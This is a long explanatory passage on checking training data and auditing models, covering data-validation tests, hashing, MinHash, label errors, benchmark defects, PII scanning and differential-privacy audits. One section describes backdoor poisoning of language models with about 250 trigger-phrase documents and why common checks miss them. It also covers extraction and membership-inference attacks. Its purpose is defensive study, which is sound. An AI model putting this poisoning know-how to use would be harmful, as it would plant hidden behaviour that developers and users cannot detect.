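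*Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026) describes a system that quarantines a batch of data if it fails its tests and alerts an engineer. Writing these tests is slow for tables with hundreds of columns, so Deequ, Amazon's tool for such tests, can suggest some from a sample of the data. Chen, Phani and Schelter (2026), in *PrismaDV*, use an invented travel company to show how the suggested tests can fail. The tests reject one batch because it contains a rare but valid guest category. They accept another in which a completed booking has no email address, which crashes the program that emails discounts to customers. The need for an address could be inferred from the program's code but not from the sample. PrismaDV therefore has a language model read the code that uses the data and write tests for the code's assumptions.

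Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on 60 small programs, each with 25 batches of data that they had deliberately damaged. The damage was harmful to the program in 673 of the 1,500 combinations and harmless in the other 827.

| Source of the tests | Harmful batches rejected | Harmless batches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ's suggestions | 560 of 673 (83%) | 693 of 827 (84%) |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 533 of 673 (79%) | 276 of 827 (33%) |
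| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 368 of 673 (55%) | 112 of 827 (14%) |

Deequ's suggested tests rejected harmful and harmless batches at almost the same rate, so an alert didn't help predict whether the program would fail. The comparison is a little unfair to Deequ, because even the harmless batches contained errors, Deequ had no access to the programs, and engineers normally edit its suggestions. PrismaDV raised far fewer false alarms, but with GPT-5 it let through 305 harmful batches. *A Model-Driven Pipeline for Data Quality Specification and Operationalization* (2026) concludes that language models are not yet reliable enough at turning quality requirements into working tests, and a miss rate of 45% supports that view.

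### Hashes and lineage records

Data can pass its tests and change afterwards, through a disk fault, a careless script or an attack. Developers detect such changes with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, while changing a single letter alters about half the bits. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If a dataset's publisher lists the hash of each file, anyone who downloads the data can recompute the hashes and compare them. The publisher can also hash the list itself, so that one short number covers the whole collection. The publisher has to keep that number somewhere an attacker can't change it, because someone who can replace both the data and the published hash can make them match.

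A lineage record lists where each file came from, when it was collected, which version of which program processed it, and its hashes before and after processing. Once someone noticed that the hiring tool's converter had dropped the second page of every CV, a lineage record would show which CVs the faulty version had processed and which models had been trained on them, though it would not have prevented the loss.

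Neither hashes nor lineage records show that the data was right in the first place. If a clerk records a 53-year-old customer's age as 35 and someone then hashes the table, the unchanged table will pass later hash checks with the mistake still in it. Similarly, a program can fill in lineage records correctly while it damages the data.

### Near-duplicates

Identical files have identical hashes, so hashing is also a cheap way to find exact copies. It fails if one comma differs, and web pages often reappear with a new date or menu. Developers usually find such near-duplicates with MinHash, a method from 1997 that is simple enough to follow by hand. Take two short notices:

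- A: the clinic opens at nine on weekdays
- B: the clinic opens at nine on Sundays

The software first cuts each text into overlapping runs of words. With three words to a run, each notice has five runs, and the two notices share four of them. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of shared runs divided by the number of different runs in the two texts together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 4/6 ≈ 0.67

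Next, a hash function gives each run a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. For each text, the software keeps only the smallest number, then repeats the process with other hash functions. The table uses three hash functions and, for simplicity, the numbers 1 to 6.

| Run of words | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the clinic opens | A and B | 4 | 2 | 5 |
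| clinic opens at | A and B | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| opens at nine | A and B | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| at nine on | A and B | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| nine on weekdays | A | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| nine on Sundays | B | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| **Smallest in A** | | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Smallest in B** | | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A text's signature is the list of its smallest numbers, one from each hash function. The signatures (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1) agree in two places out of three, which equals the Jaccard similarity, J. An exact match with only three hash functions is luck, but the two proportions are equal on average. Each of the six runs is equally likely to get the lowest number, and the two texts have the same minimum only when that run is one of the four they share, so the chance of agreement is 4/6. With k hash functions, the estimate has a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/k). *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web text,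 uses 64 hash functions, which gives a standard error of about 0.06 when the similarity is 0.5.

Signatures are short, but there are too many pairs to compare. The 26 million documents in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, the web collection from the previous section, would form about 350 trillion pairs. The software therefore divides each signature into b bands of r numbers and considers only pairs that agree on at least one whole band, which it can find by sorting. Two documents with similarity s agree on a given band with probability s^r, so the chance that they agree on at least one of the b bands is

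1 − (1 − s^r)^b

The values of b and r determine how similar two documents must be before the software is likely to pair them. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) uses 14 bands of 8 hashes, and *FineWeb2* (2025) keeps the same settings for every language. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) uses 450 bands of 20, or 9,000 hashes per document, which takes far more computing. The formula gives the following chances of pairing two documents.

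| Similarity | *SomaliWeb v1* (16 bands of 4) | FineWeb and FineWeb2 (14 of 8) | RefinedWeb (450 of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 99.98% | 92% | 99.4% |
| 0.9 | over 99.99% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |

With the Somali settings, the software pairs many documents that are only half alike, so it then computes the exact similarity of each pair and keeps those at 0.8 or above. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) also counts the edits needed to turn one document into the other. Without such a check, some false matches would remain.

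Finally, the software groups matching documents into clusters and keeps one from each. If A matches B and B matches C, all three usually end up in one cluster, even when A and C have much less in common. Deletion can also lose information, because one of the two clinic notices might be a correction of the other, and MinHash can't determine which is right.

Removing duplicates can also discard good training data. The FineWeb team first removed duplicates across all 96 of its snapshots of the web at once, and the resulting model improved only modestly. In a snapshot from 2013, the removed documents were better training data than those kept. Some pages may be unique because they were not worth copying. Some developers now record the size of each cluster of duplicates and use it to decide how often the surviving document should appear in training. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European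 Portuguese text, gives more weight to documents from larger clusters but caps the weight for very large ones, which tend to be spam or boilerplate.

### Wrong labels

A model's predictions can help find mistakes in labelled data. The best-known version of this method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied to ten widely used test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The method trains a model on part of the data and has it predict labels for the rest, so that it never predicts labels for items it was trained on. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the model gives to that class on items with that label. An item is suspect if the model's probability for a class other than its label reaches that class's threshold.

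Suppose a model gives "car" an average probability of 0.9 on road images labeled "car", and "van" an average of 0.7 on those labeled "van". An image labeled "car" is suspect if the model gives "van" a probability of at least 0.7, and an image labeled "van" is suspect if the model gives "car" at least 0.9. The separate thresholds account for the model being generally less sure about vans.

Northcutt and colleagues then asked people to review the suspect items, who confirmed about half of them as errors. From this, the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. Because only about half the flagged items were errors, the list is too inaccurate for automatic deletion, but it saves reviewers a lot of reading. At an error rate of 3.3%, a reviewer checking random items would have to look at about 30 to find one error.

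Confident learning is good at finding scattered label errors but poor at finding consistent ones. If every annotator labels pickup trucks as vans, the model learns to predict the same wrong label, and the error goes undetected. The method also flags unusual items whose labels are correct.

Much of the data for training chatbots has no fixed classes. Instead, an annotator marks the better of two replies, so a label error means that the worse reply was marked as better. *Safactory* (2025), a technical report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a data-checking tool that uses an AI judge to look for these errors. The tool has 23 checkers for 13 kinds of risk. Some are fixed rules, such as patterns for passwords and bank card numbers, and others are trained classifiers or AI judges. One checker looks for planted documents by measuring how each example would change a model's weights and searching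 the whole dataset for unusual clusters.

The laboratory tested the tool on about 100 faulty examples of each kind. It found 80.46% of them on average, against 48.62% for the best alternative. Specialised safety models did very well within their own field, with one finding 99% of harmful content, but they missed most of the swapped labels and planted backdoors. Using several methods together widened the range of faults the tool could find. However, the comparison gives no rate of false alarms, so a checker that flagged every example would have scored 100%.

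### Poisoned documents

Attackers often use data poisoning to create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a chosen phrase appears in the input and then does what the attacker wants. Ordinary tests of the finished model are unlikely to contain the phrase, so the model passes them. Anyone can publish a web page containing poisoned text, and a developer may later collect it along with billions of others.

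*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, as researchers had assumed. Such a requirement would have made large models hard to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models received more data, as is usual. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean text to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document began with the opening of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

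The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. They trained models to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

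This weakens any check that works with percentages. In a collection the size of Slovak FineWeb2, 250 documents would be about 0.001% of the total. A summary such as ETSI's integrity score would barely change even if it counted all of them as faulty. A rule that accepts datasets with fewer than 0.1% suspicious documents would accept this one, and an attacker could insert more documents without breaking the rule as the dataset grew.

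Random sampling also loses its main advantage, which is that the number of documents a reader needs doesn't grow with the collection. That holds only if the fault affects a fixed share p of the documents. If 250 of N documents are poisoned, the required sample of 3/p becomes 3N/250, or about 1.2% of the collection at any size. For the Slovak corpus that means almost 318,000 documents, which would take one person more than five years to read, and that person would have to recognise the poison on sight.

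Duplicate detection would not help with these documents, because each has a different opening and different random text. A filter for unnatural language might well catch their gibberish, but an attacker with a subtler aim could write fluent pages. Hashes protect data only after someone has collected it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. If that happened just before a developer took a copy, the poisoned copy would still pass a hash check. More promising checks search for a pattern and raise an alarm at a small absolute number of matches, for example when the same odd phrase appears on a few dozen unrelated sites. Lineage records can then show where the pages came from.

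False alarms limit how useful a detector can be in a large collection. Suppose a detector found 80% of poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 1% of sound ones. In the Slovak corpus, it would catch 200 of 250 poisoned documents, but reviewers would have to pick them out from about 265,000 false alarms.

The attack in the study was simple. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German weakened as training continued on clean data. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that defenders have some advantage, because they can inspect both the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the documents.

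### An AI agent with 300 documents to read

In work published in October 2026, Šuppa and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could find unknown faults in the Slovak part of FineWeb2. Developers had already filtered the documents for language and quality and removed near-duplicates.

The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, had eleven tools and could not change anything. It could count documents by web address, date or language score, search the text, draw samples, and measure how many documents met a condition. Each document it read used up one of 300 inspections, but counting used none. Its instructions were to find systematic defects. They did not name any type of defect or mention Czech, which software often mistakes for the closely related Slovak. For each finding, the agent had to write a selector, a database condition that picks out the affected documents. It then measured how common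 they were and recorded any sound documents that the selector caught by mistake.

Three runs each cost $2.21 to $2.84 and used 173 to 197 inspections. Together they produced seven different findings. To check the findings, a native Slovak speaker labelled documents without knowing why each had been included. A document counted as defective if it was not really Slovak or was junk. The table shows the results.

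| Finding | Selector | Share of corpus | Defective, according to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written content farm | Address ends in firebaseapp.com or web.app | 5.32% | 14 of 19 |
| Adult keyword spam | At least 3 words on a profanity list | 0.39% | 16 of 19 |
| Adult spam on foreign domains | The same, excluding .sk and .cz addresses | 0.36% | 10 of 12 |
| Machine-translated articles | Address begins with "slo." | 0.28% | 1 of 14 |
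| Adult link pages | More than 5 words on a profanity list | 0.20% | 20 of 20 |
| Mixed Czech and Slovak | Three language identifiers all answer "Czech" | 0.17% | 17 of 21 |
| Czech labelled as Slovak | The same, excluding the content farm | 0.12% | 9 of 17 |

In a random comparison group, 2 of 25 documents were defective. The labels therefore support six of the seven findings, although several overlap and Šuppa and colleagues count only four underlying problems. The samples are small, so the content farm's true defect rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 88%. The only annotator labelled 255 of the 358 documents drawn, and the definition of junk became clearer partway through.

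The rejection of this finding may reflect the labelling as much as the agent's accuracy. The agent reported that hundreds of unrelated sites carried the same health articles, machine-translated from Russian. The annotator saw one document at a time, without its web address, and followed guidelines that accepted a decent translation as good text. A fluent article would therefore count as sound even if a hundred sites had published it.

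All three runs found the content farm. It consists of 1,408,437 pages on 2,851 web addresses, many with names based on phrases such as "how to get rich". The pages are made of scraps of text about money and other subjects. They are longer than average, so they contain 12.3% of all the words in the corpus. The farm was almost absent before 2022 and accounted for 38.7% of one snapshot in 2023.

The farm's pages had passed every filter, with an average language score of 0.98 and almost no near-duplicates. When Šuppa and colleagues tried stricter limits on language score, duplication and agreement between language identifiers, 86.6% of the farm's pages still passed, compared with 52.0% of the rest of the corpus. Tightening the existing filters would therefore have removed a larger share of the good documents than of the bad ones. The farm could be identified by its web address, which the filters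 did not use.

The Czech findings show how several weak checks can combine into a strong one. On a set of deliberately difficult sentences, one of the three language identifiers recognised only 22% of the Slovak ones, but when all three labelled a sentence Czech, they were right 256 times out of 257. On sentences equally valid in both languages, however, all three chose Czech 28.5% of the time, so requiring agreement can still mislabel short, informal Slovak as Czech.

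### From findings to repeatable tests

Each selector became a test that anyone can run on a later version of the corpus without an AI model. A test fails if the problem grows to more than 1.2 times its measured share. Running all seven tests takes 0.7 seconds. Having the same model classify every document would cost between $12,309 and $90,456, depending on how much overhead is included, and that cost would recur with each new version. This comparison favors the tests because the 0.7 seconds excludes the time earlier software took to compute the language scores, profanity counts and other columns they use for the whole corpus.

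Those columns can be missing. When the team ran the tests on the original FineWeb2 release, which has fewer columns, five of the seven could not work, and the software reported them as unmeasurable. Software that didn't check for missing columns would have found no matching documents and reported a pass. The tests also detect only known patterns. Nobody knows what share of the spam or Czech text they catch, and they would miss a content farm that moved to another web host.

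Finding the faults did not require an agent. Šuppa and colleagues chose 300 documents in each of four simple ways, such as taking those with the lowest language scores, and showed the start of each document to the same model without any tools. This produced four selectors that the human labels supported, compared with two or three for each agent run, and cost $1.03, less than half as much. Even the random sample of 300 contained about 16 pages from the content farm, enough for the model to notice it.

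The agent did more work on each finding. It measured the exact share of the corpus affected, explained why the filters had missed the problem and looked for evidence against its own theory. For the simple samples, the researchers measured the shares themselves. That takes one database query per selector, so a short script could probably do it. On this evidence, someone auditing a similar corpus should start with a few well-chosen samples and use an agent for whatever remains unexplained. The experiment covered only one language and three runs of one model, so it is unclear how well this advice applies to other collections.

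### Errors in test sets

Developers also need sound data to test a finished model. If the answer key is wrong, a model loses marks for correct answers. Tests for AI agents are especially prone to such errors because each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and software environment must fit together, and they may not do so even when each looks fine on its own.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that compares the parts of each task. A language model receives all four parts at once. In a single reply, it examines the purpose of the task, the reference solution, the scoring, the instructions and the environment, then merges findings that have the same cause. BenchGuard also applies some fixed rules alongside the model. Every finding cites the conflicting lines so that an expert can check it.

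The team first tried BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to review. It found 12 defects, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. In one task, the instructions named a file of heart recordings sampled 1,000 times a second, while the reference solution used a file sampled 100 times a second. In another, the instructions asked for a list of chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the scoring program looked for drug names, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Expert review had therefore missed real errors. The share of all errors that BenchGuard finds can't be estimated from this test, because the 12 defects include only those it found.

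A second trial provides a better estimate. Experts had independently revised 17 of 50 biology tasks in the BIXBench benchmark, correcting 24 issues. Tu and colleagues ran BenchGuard with five language models, which between them identified 20 of the 24 issues exactly. The best single model identified 13. The audit took less than 12 minutes and cost $14.38.

The five models also produced 383 findings, many of them repeats, and an expert has to decide which are real. Tu and colleagues went through the 272 that did not match any of the experts' corrections. Most were minor points or matters of scientific judgement, but 24 pointed to likely errors in five tasks. Sorting them took under an hour. In one task, the reference solution left out two biological samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models flagged the omission, which the expert reviewers had not marked.

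## Checking what a model reveals about people in its training data

A company that trains a chatbot on its customers' emails has three separate privacy questions to answer. Do the emails contain personal details? Can someone get the chatbot to repeat those details? And can someone work out that the training data included a particular customer's emails?

A phone number may be in the training data without the model ever producing it. A model may also never repeat a word of a patient's record but still behave differently on that record than on others, which is enough to show that the patient was in the data. If all the records came from an addiction clinic, being in the data is itself sensitive. Scanning the data can show whether it contains personal information, but not whether the model will repeat that information or reveal whose records were used.

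### Scanning for names and numbers

Scanners can use fixed patterns to find details with a regular form, such as email addresses and bank card numbers. Names have no regular form, so scanners look for them with named entity recognition, in which a trained classifier labels the words that refer to people, places or organisations.

Developers usually report a scanner's recall, which is another word for sensitivity: the share of real details that it finds. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), a study of search records prepared for release under the EU's Digital Markets Act, cites an earlier evaluation that called 95% recall acceptable for highly sensitive health information. If a collection contains 10 million personal details, a scanner with 95% recall leaves

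10,000,000 × (1 − 0.95) = 500,000

of them in place. Documents with several details fare worse. If the scanner missed details independently of one another, it would find all five in a letter with probability 0.95^5, or 77%, so nearly a quarter of such letters would keep at least one. Real misses are not independent. A scanner that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably fail every time, and the same people stay exposed throughout the collection.

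Users of a cleaned dataset may not know the recall of the scanner that cleaned it. The researchers who studied the search records did not, and could only assume that the scanner had missed names and numbers at an unknown rate.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) measured the recall of four widely used personal-information scanners. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against US tobacco companies, which researchers use to test software that sorts documents. Among 1,773 pages that people had already annotated, Presidio found 97% of those with a Social Security number, Google's scanner 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft Azure's 70%. Larson and Leach wanted to find 11 kinds of personal detail. All four scanners could detect two of these, Social Security numbers and ages, but none could detect seven of the others. Some could find an address but couldn't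 tell whether it was someone's home address or part of an employer's letterhead.

A team of nine people therefore annotated the collection by hand. They found sensitive details on 15,956 pages, including 2,342 Social Security numbers. At the measured rates, Presidio would have missed about 70 of those numbers and Azure about 700. So manual review is feasible for 400,000 pages when the material justifies the effort. But about half of the pages had only one expert reader, and any detail that reader missed would go undetected.

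Larson and Leach then replaced each detail with an invented one of the same type, in matching print, instead of covering it with a black box. This gives some protection to details that the annotators missed, because a reader can't assume that a plausible number is real. The replacements also did little harm to the data, since a document classifier gave the same answers before and after on all 445 résumés tested.

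The largest collections are too large to annotate by hand. CommonPool, a public dataset for training image models, has 12.8 billion images with captions. Its creators used software to detect faces so that they could be blurred in users' copies, and in their own test the software found 90.53% of the faces. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined a random 0.1% of the collection and estimated that the blurring misses at least 100 million images of real faces. They also found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 images show résumés. Even a few such images may bring a dataset under data protection law. The blurring is optional, and CommonPool includes the coordinates of every face the software detected, which also helps anyone who wants to extract faces.

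Even perfect recall would not make a text anonymous, because ordinary facts can identify someone when combined, as with age and native country in ETSI's k-anonymity example. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) used details such as routine social activities to infer people's age or history of substance use from text that a removal tool had already processed. By their measure, Azure's tool failed to protect 74% of the information in MedQA, a set of medical questions.

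### Getting a model to repeat its training data

A model has memorised a record if it can reproduce that record, not just the patterns the record shares with others. Hong and colleagues cite work in which researchers extracted memorised text, including personal details, from ChatGPT, and other work in which image generators produced almost exact copies of training images.

The usual test gives the model the opening of a training record and compares its continuation with the real one. A match alone proves little, because almost any language model will continue "please do not hesitate to" with "contact me". Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, correct for such lucky guesses. They give the model 50 tokens of a training text, ask for the next ten, and count a success if the answer is within a few edits of the original. They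 then repeat the test on similar texts the model has never seen, and subtract those successes from the first count. If a model completed 300 of 3,000 texts from its training data and 12 of 3,000 unseen ones, the difference of 288 would be evidence of memorisation.

The result of an extraction test depends on the prompt. Someone who does not know how a letter begins may fail to extract it, even though a different prompt would work.

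### Membership inference and canaries

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether its training data included a given record. It is easier than extraction because the attacker already has the record and needs only a yes or no. Most methods rely on the fact that training makes a model better at predicting the text it was trained on. For a model that a company has fine-tuned on private data, Mitchell and colleagues compute the score

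s = log Pr(text | tuned model) − log Pr(text | original model)

Subtracting the probability before tuning corrects for text that any model can easily predict. A standard legal disclaimer gets a high probability both before and after tuning, so its score is near zero, while the probability of an unusual personal email may rise sharply if the tuning data included it.

The attacker guesses "in the training data" when the score exceeds some threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of training records that get this guess, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of other records that get it. Privacy researchers often report the TPR at an FPR of 1%, because average accuracy can hide serious leaks. An attack that identifies 20 of 100 training records with almost no false alarms is a danger to those 20 people, even though it misses the other 80.

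Measuring these rates requires records that the auditor knows were or were not in the training data. Canaries are records made up for this purpose. The auditor writes a large set of them, inserts a random half into the training data and keeps the rest as a control group. Because the split is random, a systematic difference in scores between the two groups must come from training. Canaries contain nobody's private information, so the auditor can read them freely and insert several copies to see how repetition affects leakage.

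### Differential privacy and the audit bound

The limit that differential privacy places on the effect of any one record has an exact definition. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible results,

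Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely one record can make any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. When δ is close to zero, one record can make a result up to about 1.1 times as likely at ε = 0.1, 20 times as likely at ε = 3, and almost 3,000 times as likely at ε = 8. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) describes ε values of 8 or more as typical for language models, so a formal guarantee can permit substantial leakage.

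Developers usually obtain the guarantee with a training method called DP-SGD. At each step, it limits how much each record can change the model's weights, then adds random noise. More noise gives a smaller ε but makes the model less accurate, often most of all for small groups.

The definition also limits how well membership inference can work, and auditors use that limit in reverse. Let D contain a canary and D′ be the same data without it, and let S be all the results that lead the attacker to guess "in the training data". Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the true-positive rate and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the false-positive rate, so the definition requires

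TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Subtracting δ, dividing by the FPR and taking logarithms gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose an attack detects 20% of canaries at a false-positive rate of 1%, and δ is negligible. Then ε is at least ln(0.20 / 0.01), or about 3.0, so a developer's claim that ε = 1 would be wrong.

The two rates are estimates, however, and the auditor has to allow for bad luck. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, describe the standard method, which replaces each rate with the unfavourable end of its confidence interval. Imagine an auditor who trains 100 models with the canary and 100 without it, and gets 20 correct detections and one false alarm. At 95% confidence, the TPR could be as low as 12.7% and the FPR as high as 5.4%, so the audit proves only that ε is at least about 0.8. With 3,000 models of each sort and the same rates, the bound is about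 2.6. (Auditors also compute a matching bound from correct guesses that the canary was absent, and use whichever is larger.)

Whatever the sample size, the result is a lower bound on leakage, based on one attack method and one set of canaries. A better attack might reveal more, and some real records may be more exposed than any canary. An audit that finds ε ≥ 0 has detected no leakage, but a weak audit of a very leaky model would give the same result. Only a mathematical proof about the training procedure can give an upper bound.

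Such proofs still need checking, because the software may not do what the proof assumes. Xiang and colleagues list cases where a published analysis was wrong, where rounding in computer arithmetic leaked information, and where developers mishandled the starting value for the random noise. An audit can expose such errors but cannot certify that a model is safe.

### From thousands of training runs to one

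Each run of the standard audit yields one guess about one canary, so auditors have needed thousands of runs. That is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed how to get a valid bound from a single run. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, set out the steps:

1. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data.
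2. The developer trains the model once.
3. The auditor computes a membership score for every canary.
4. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about those in between.
5. The number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε.

All the guesses concern the same model, so they aren't independent, and ordinary confidence intervals don't apply. Steinke and colleagues proved a bound that holds despite this dependence, but it can be far below the true value. Xiang and colleagues report that the bound came close to the true value only when δ was exactly zero, which excludes the usual forms of DP-SGD.

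Canaries can also interfere with one another. If two canaries are nearly the same email, training on one also makes the other easier to predict, so the one left out looks as if it had been in the data. Dagréou and colleagues therefore select canaries that have a strong effect on their own scores and little effect on each other's, and then adjust them further. This improved detection on small image classifiers and reduced the computation needed to design canaries by up to a factor of 100 compared with earlier methods. Designing canaries can otherwise take so much computation that a one-run audit loses its advantage.

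Better statistics help too. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, point out that earlier one-run methods turn each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess, which discards information about how high the score was. They instead fit one bell curve to the scores of the included canaries and another to the scores of the rest, and calculate ε from the two curves. On an image classifier whose training method had a theoretical limit of ε = 8, the three approaches gave these lower bounds:

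| One-run method | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|
| Steinke and colleagues (2023) | about 3.3 |
| A later refinement of that method | about 4.7 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | about 6.7 |

If a programming error had raised the true ε to 8 in a product that promised 5, only the last of these would have exposed it. However, Agrawal and colleagues need white-box access to the noisy update at every training step, which an outside auditor rarely gets. Their bound also assumes that the scores follow bell curves. They prove that this assumption becomes more accurate as the number of training steps grows, but the earlier method does not need it.

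### Google's audit of a model tuned on Enron's emails

Mitchell and colleagues at Google published a one-run audit of a language model in June 2026. They fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on about 466,000 emails from the energy company Enron that had become public during a federal investigation. To save computing, they used the common method of training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Most of their tests did not use differential privacy.

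Their main contribution is a way to write canaries. They asked Gemma for realistic internal emails from an American energy company around the year 2000, and raised the temperature, which makes a language model choose unlikely words more often. At a temperature of 0.8, the emails read normally, and one is about a delayed propane delivery. At 2.0, they start sensibly and then become incoherent, and at 3.0 they are mostly a jumble of words in different scripts. For each temperature, the team generated 6,000 canaries, put a random 3,000 into the training data and kept the rest out. In the main tests, each canary appeared ten times, so canaries replaced 6.4% of the emails.

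The best temperature depended on the attack. Membership inference detected high-temperature canaries most easily, and at the highest temperatures its scores separated the two sets perfectly. Extraction worked best at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5, because bizarre text is hard to reproduce word for word, even though it is easy to recognise. Completely random strings did worse than the generated canaries when there were few copies, apparently because this kind of fine-tuning has too little capacity to memorise noise.

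The team also audited synthetic data. Companies sometimes keep a tuned model private and release only text it generates, on the theory that invented emails don't expose real people. Mitchell and colleagues had the tuned model write 100,000 emails and trained a second copy of Gemma on them. They then tested whether the second model predicted the original canaries better than the control set. It had not been trained on any canaries, so any difference had to come through the synthetic emails. The table shows the share of canaries that the audit detected at a 1% false-positive rate, where guessing would detect 1%. The earlier method counts pairs of neighbouring tokens in the synthetic text.

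| Canaries | Earlier method, 10 copies | Second model, 10 copies | Second model, 3 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated at temperature 0.8 | 1.2% | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| Generated at temperature 2.0 | 1.5% | 32.7% | 2.4% |
| Generated at temperature 3.0 | 1.5% | 24.3% | 1.8% |
| Real Enron emails | 1.4% | 12.3% | not tested |
| Random tokens | 1.3% | 2.4% | not tested |

An auditor using the earlier method would have found almost nothing in the same synthetic emails, although some canaries could be partly reconstructed from the second model. Releasing only synthetic data leaked considerably less than releasing the tuned model, but it did not eliminate the leakage.

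With ten copies of each email, detecting 32.7% at a 1% false-positive rate gives a lower bound on ε of ln 32.7, or about 3.5, before any allowance for sampling error. That bound is for the ten copies together, and under differential privacy the limit for ten records can be up to ten times the limit for one, so the result proves a lower bound of only about 0.35 for a single email. With three copies, detection was not far above chance. The danger is greatest for text that recurs, such as an address at the foot of every message someone sends.

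A smaller experiment shows how much an audit depends on its canaries. Mitchell and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma with DP-SGD, using very little noise and one copy of each canary. They regarded leakage as worrying if an attack could detect 75% of canaries at a 25% false-positive rate, which corresponds to an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1. Only their generated canaries revealed leakage above that level, so an audit using random strings or real emails would have raised no concern. They therefore call a low-leakage result necessary but often insufficient for considering a model private.

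Once the canaries are in the data, the audit takes little compute. Tuning the model took four hours on 32 chips, and computing the scores took about ten minutes. The synthetic-data audit takes more compute because it needs a second model, which takes as long to train as the first. The study covers one dataset. Very strange canaries can make the final model slightly worse, so a company auditing a real product would probably insert fewer of them.

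### Old text and new text

Canaries only help if someone planted them in the training data before the model was trained. Without them, an auditor has to compare texts that were in the training data with texts that were not. For a while, researchers separated the two by date, treating text from before a model's training cutoff as members and text from after it as non-members, and several membership attacks appeared to work well.

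Rossi and colleagues explain why such results were misleading. Newer text mentions different people and events, and differs in wording and formatting. An attack can therefore separate members from non-members by the age of the text, without detecting any trace of training. Researchers who repeated the tests on members and non-members from the same period found that most attacks did no better than guessing.

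One safeguard is to run a blind baseline, a classifier that uses the texts but never queries the model. If it can tell members from non-members, the two groups differ in some way unrelated to training, so an attack's success on them does not prove that the model memorised anything.

These failures are consistent with Google's results, because a canary that appears ten times during fine-tuning leaves a much stronger trace than a web page that appears once among billions in the training data. The failures also do not show that large models forget single documents, since a stronger attack might still detect them.

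### Natural identifiers

In a June 2026 study, Rossi and colleagues found a substitute for planted canaries in text already on the web. Code repositories and forums are full of random strings, such as file hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses, which the researchers call natural identifiers. A hash of a given type is a fixed number of random characters, so anyone can generate new ones that are just as plausible. The auditor takes a passage containing a real hash, makes copies with a different random hash in each, and checks whether the model predicts the real one best. The surrounding text is identical, so its age cannot affect the comparison.

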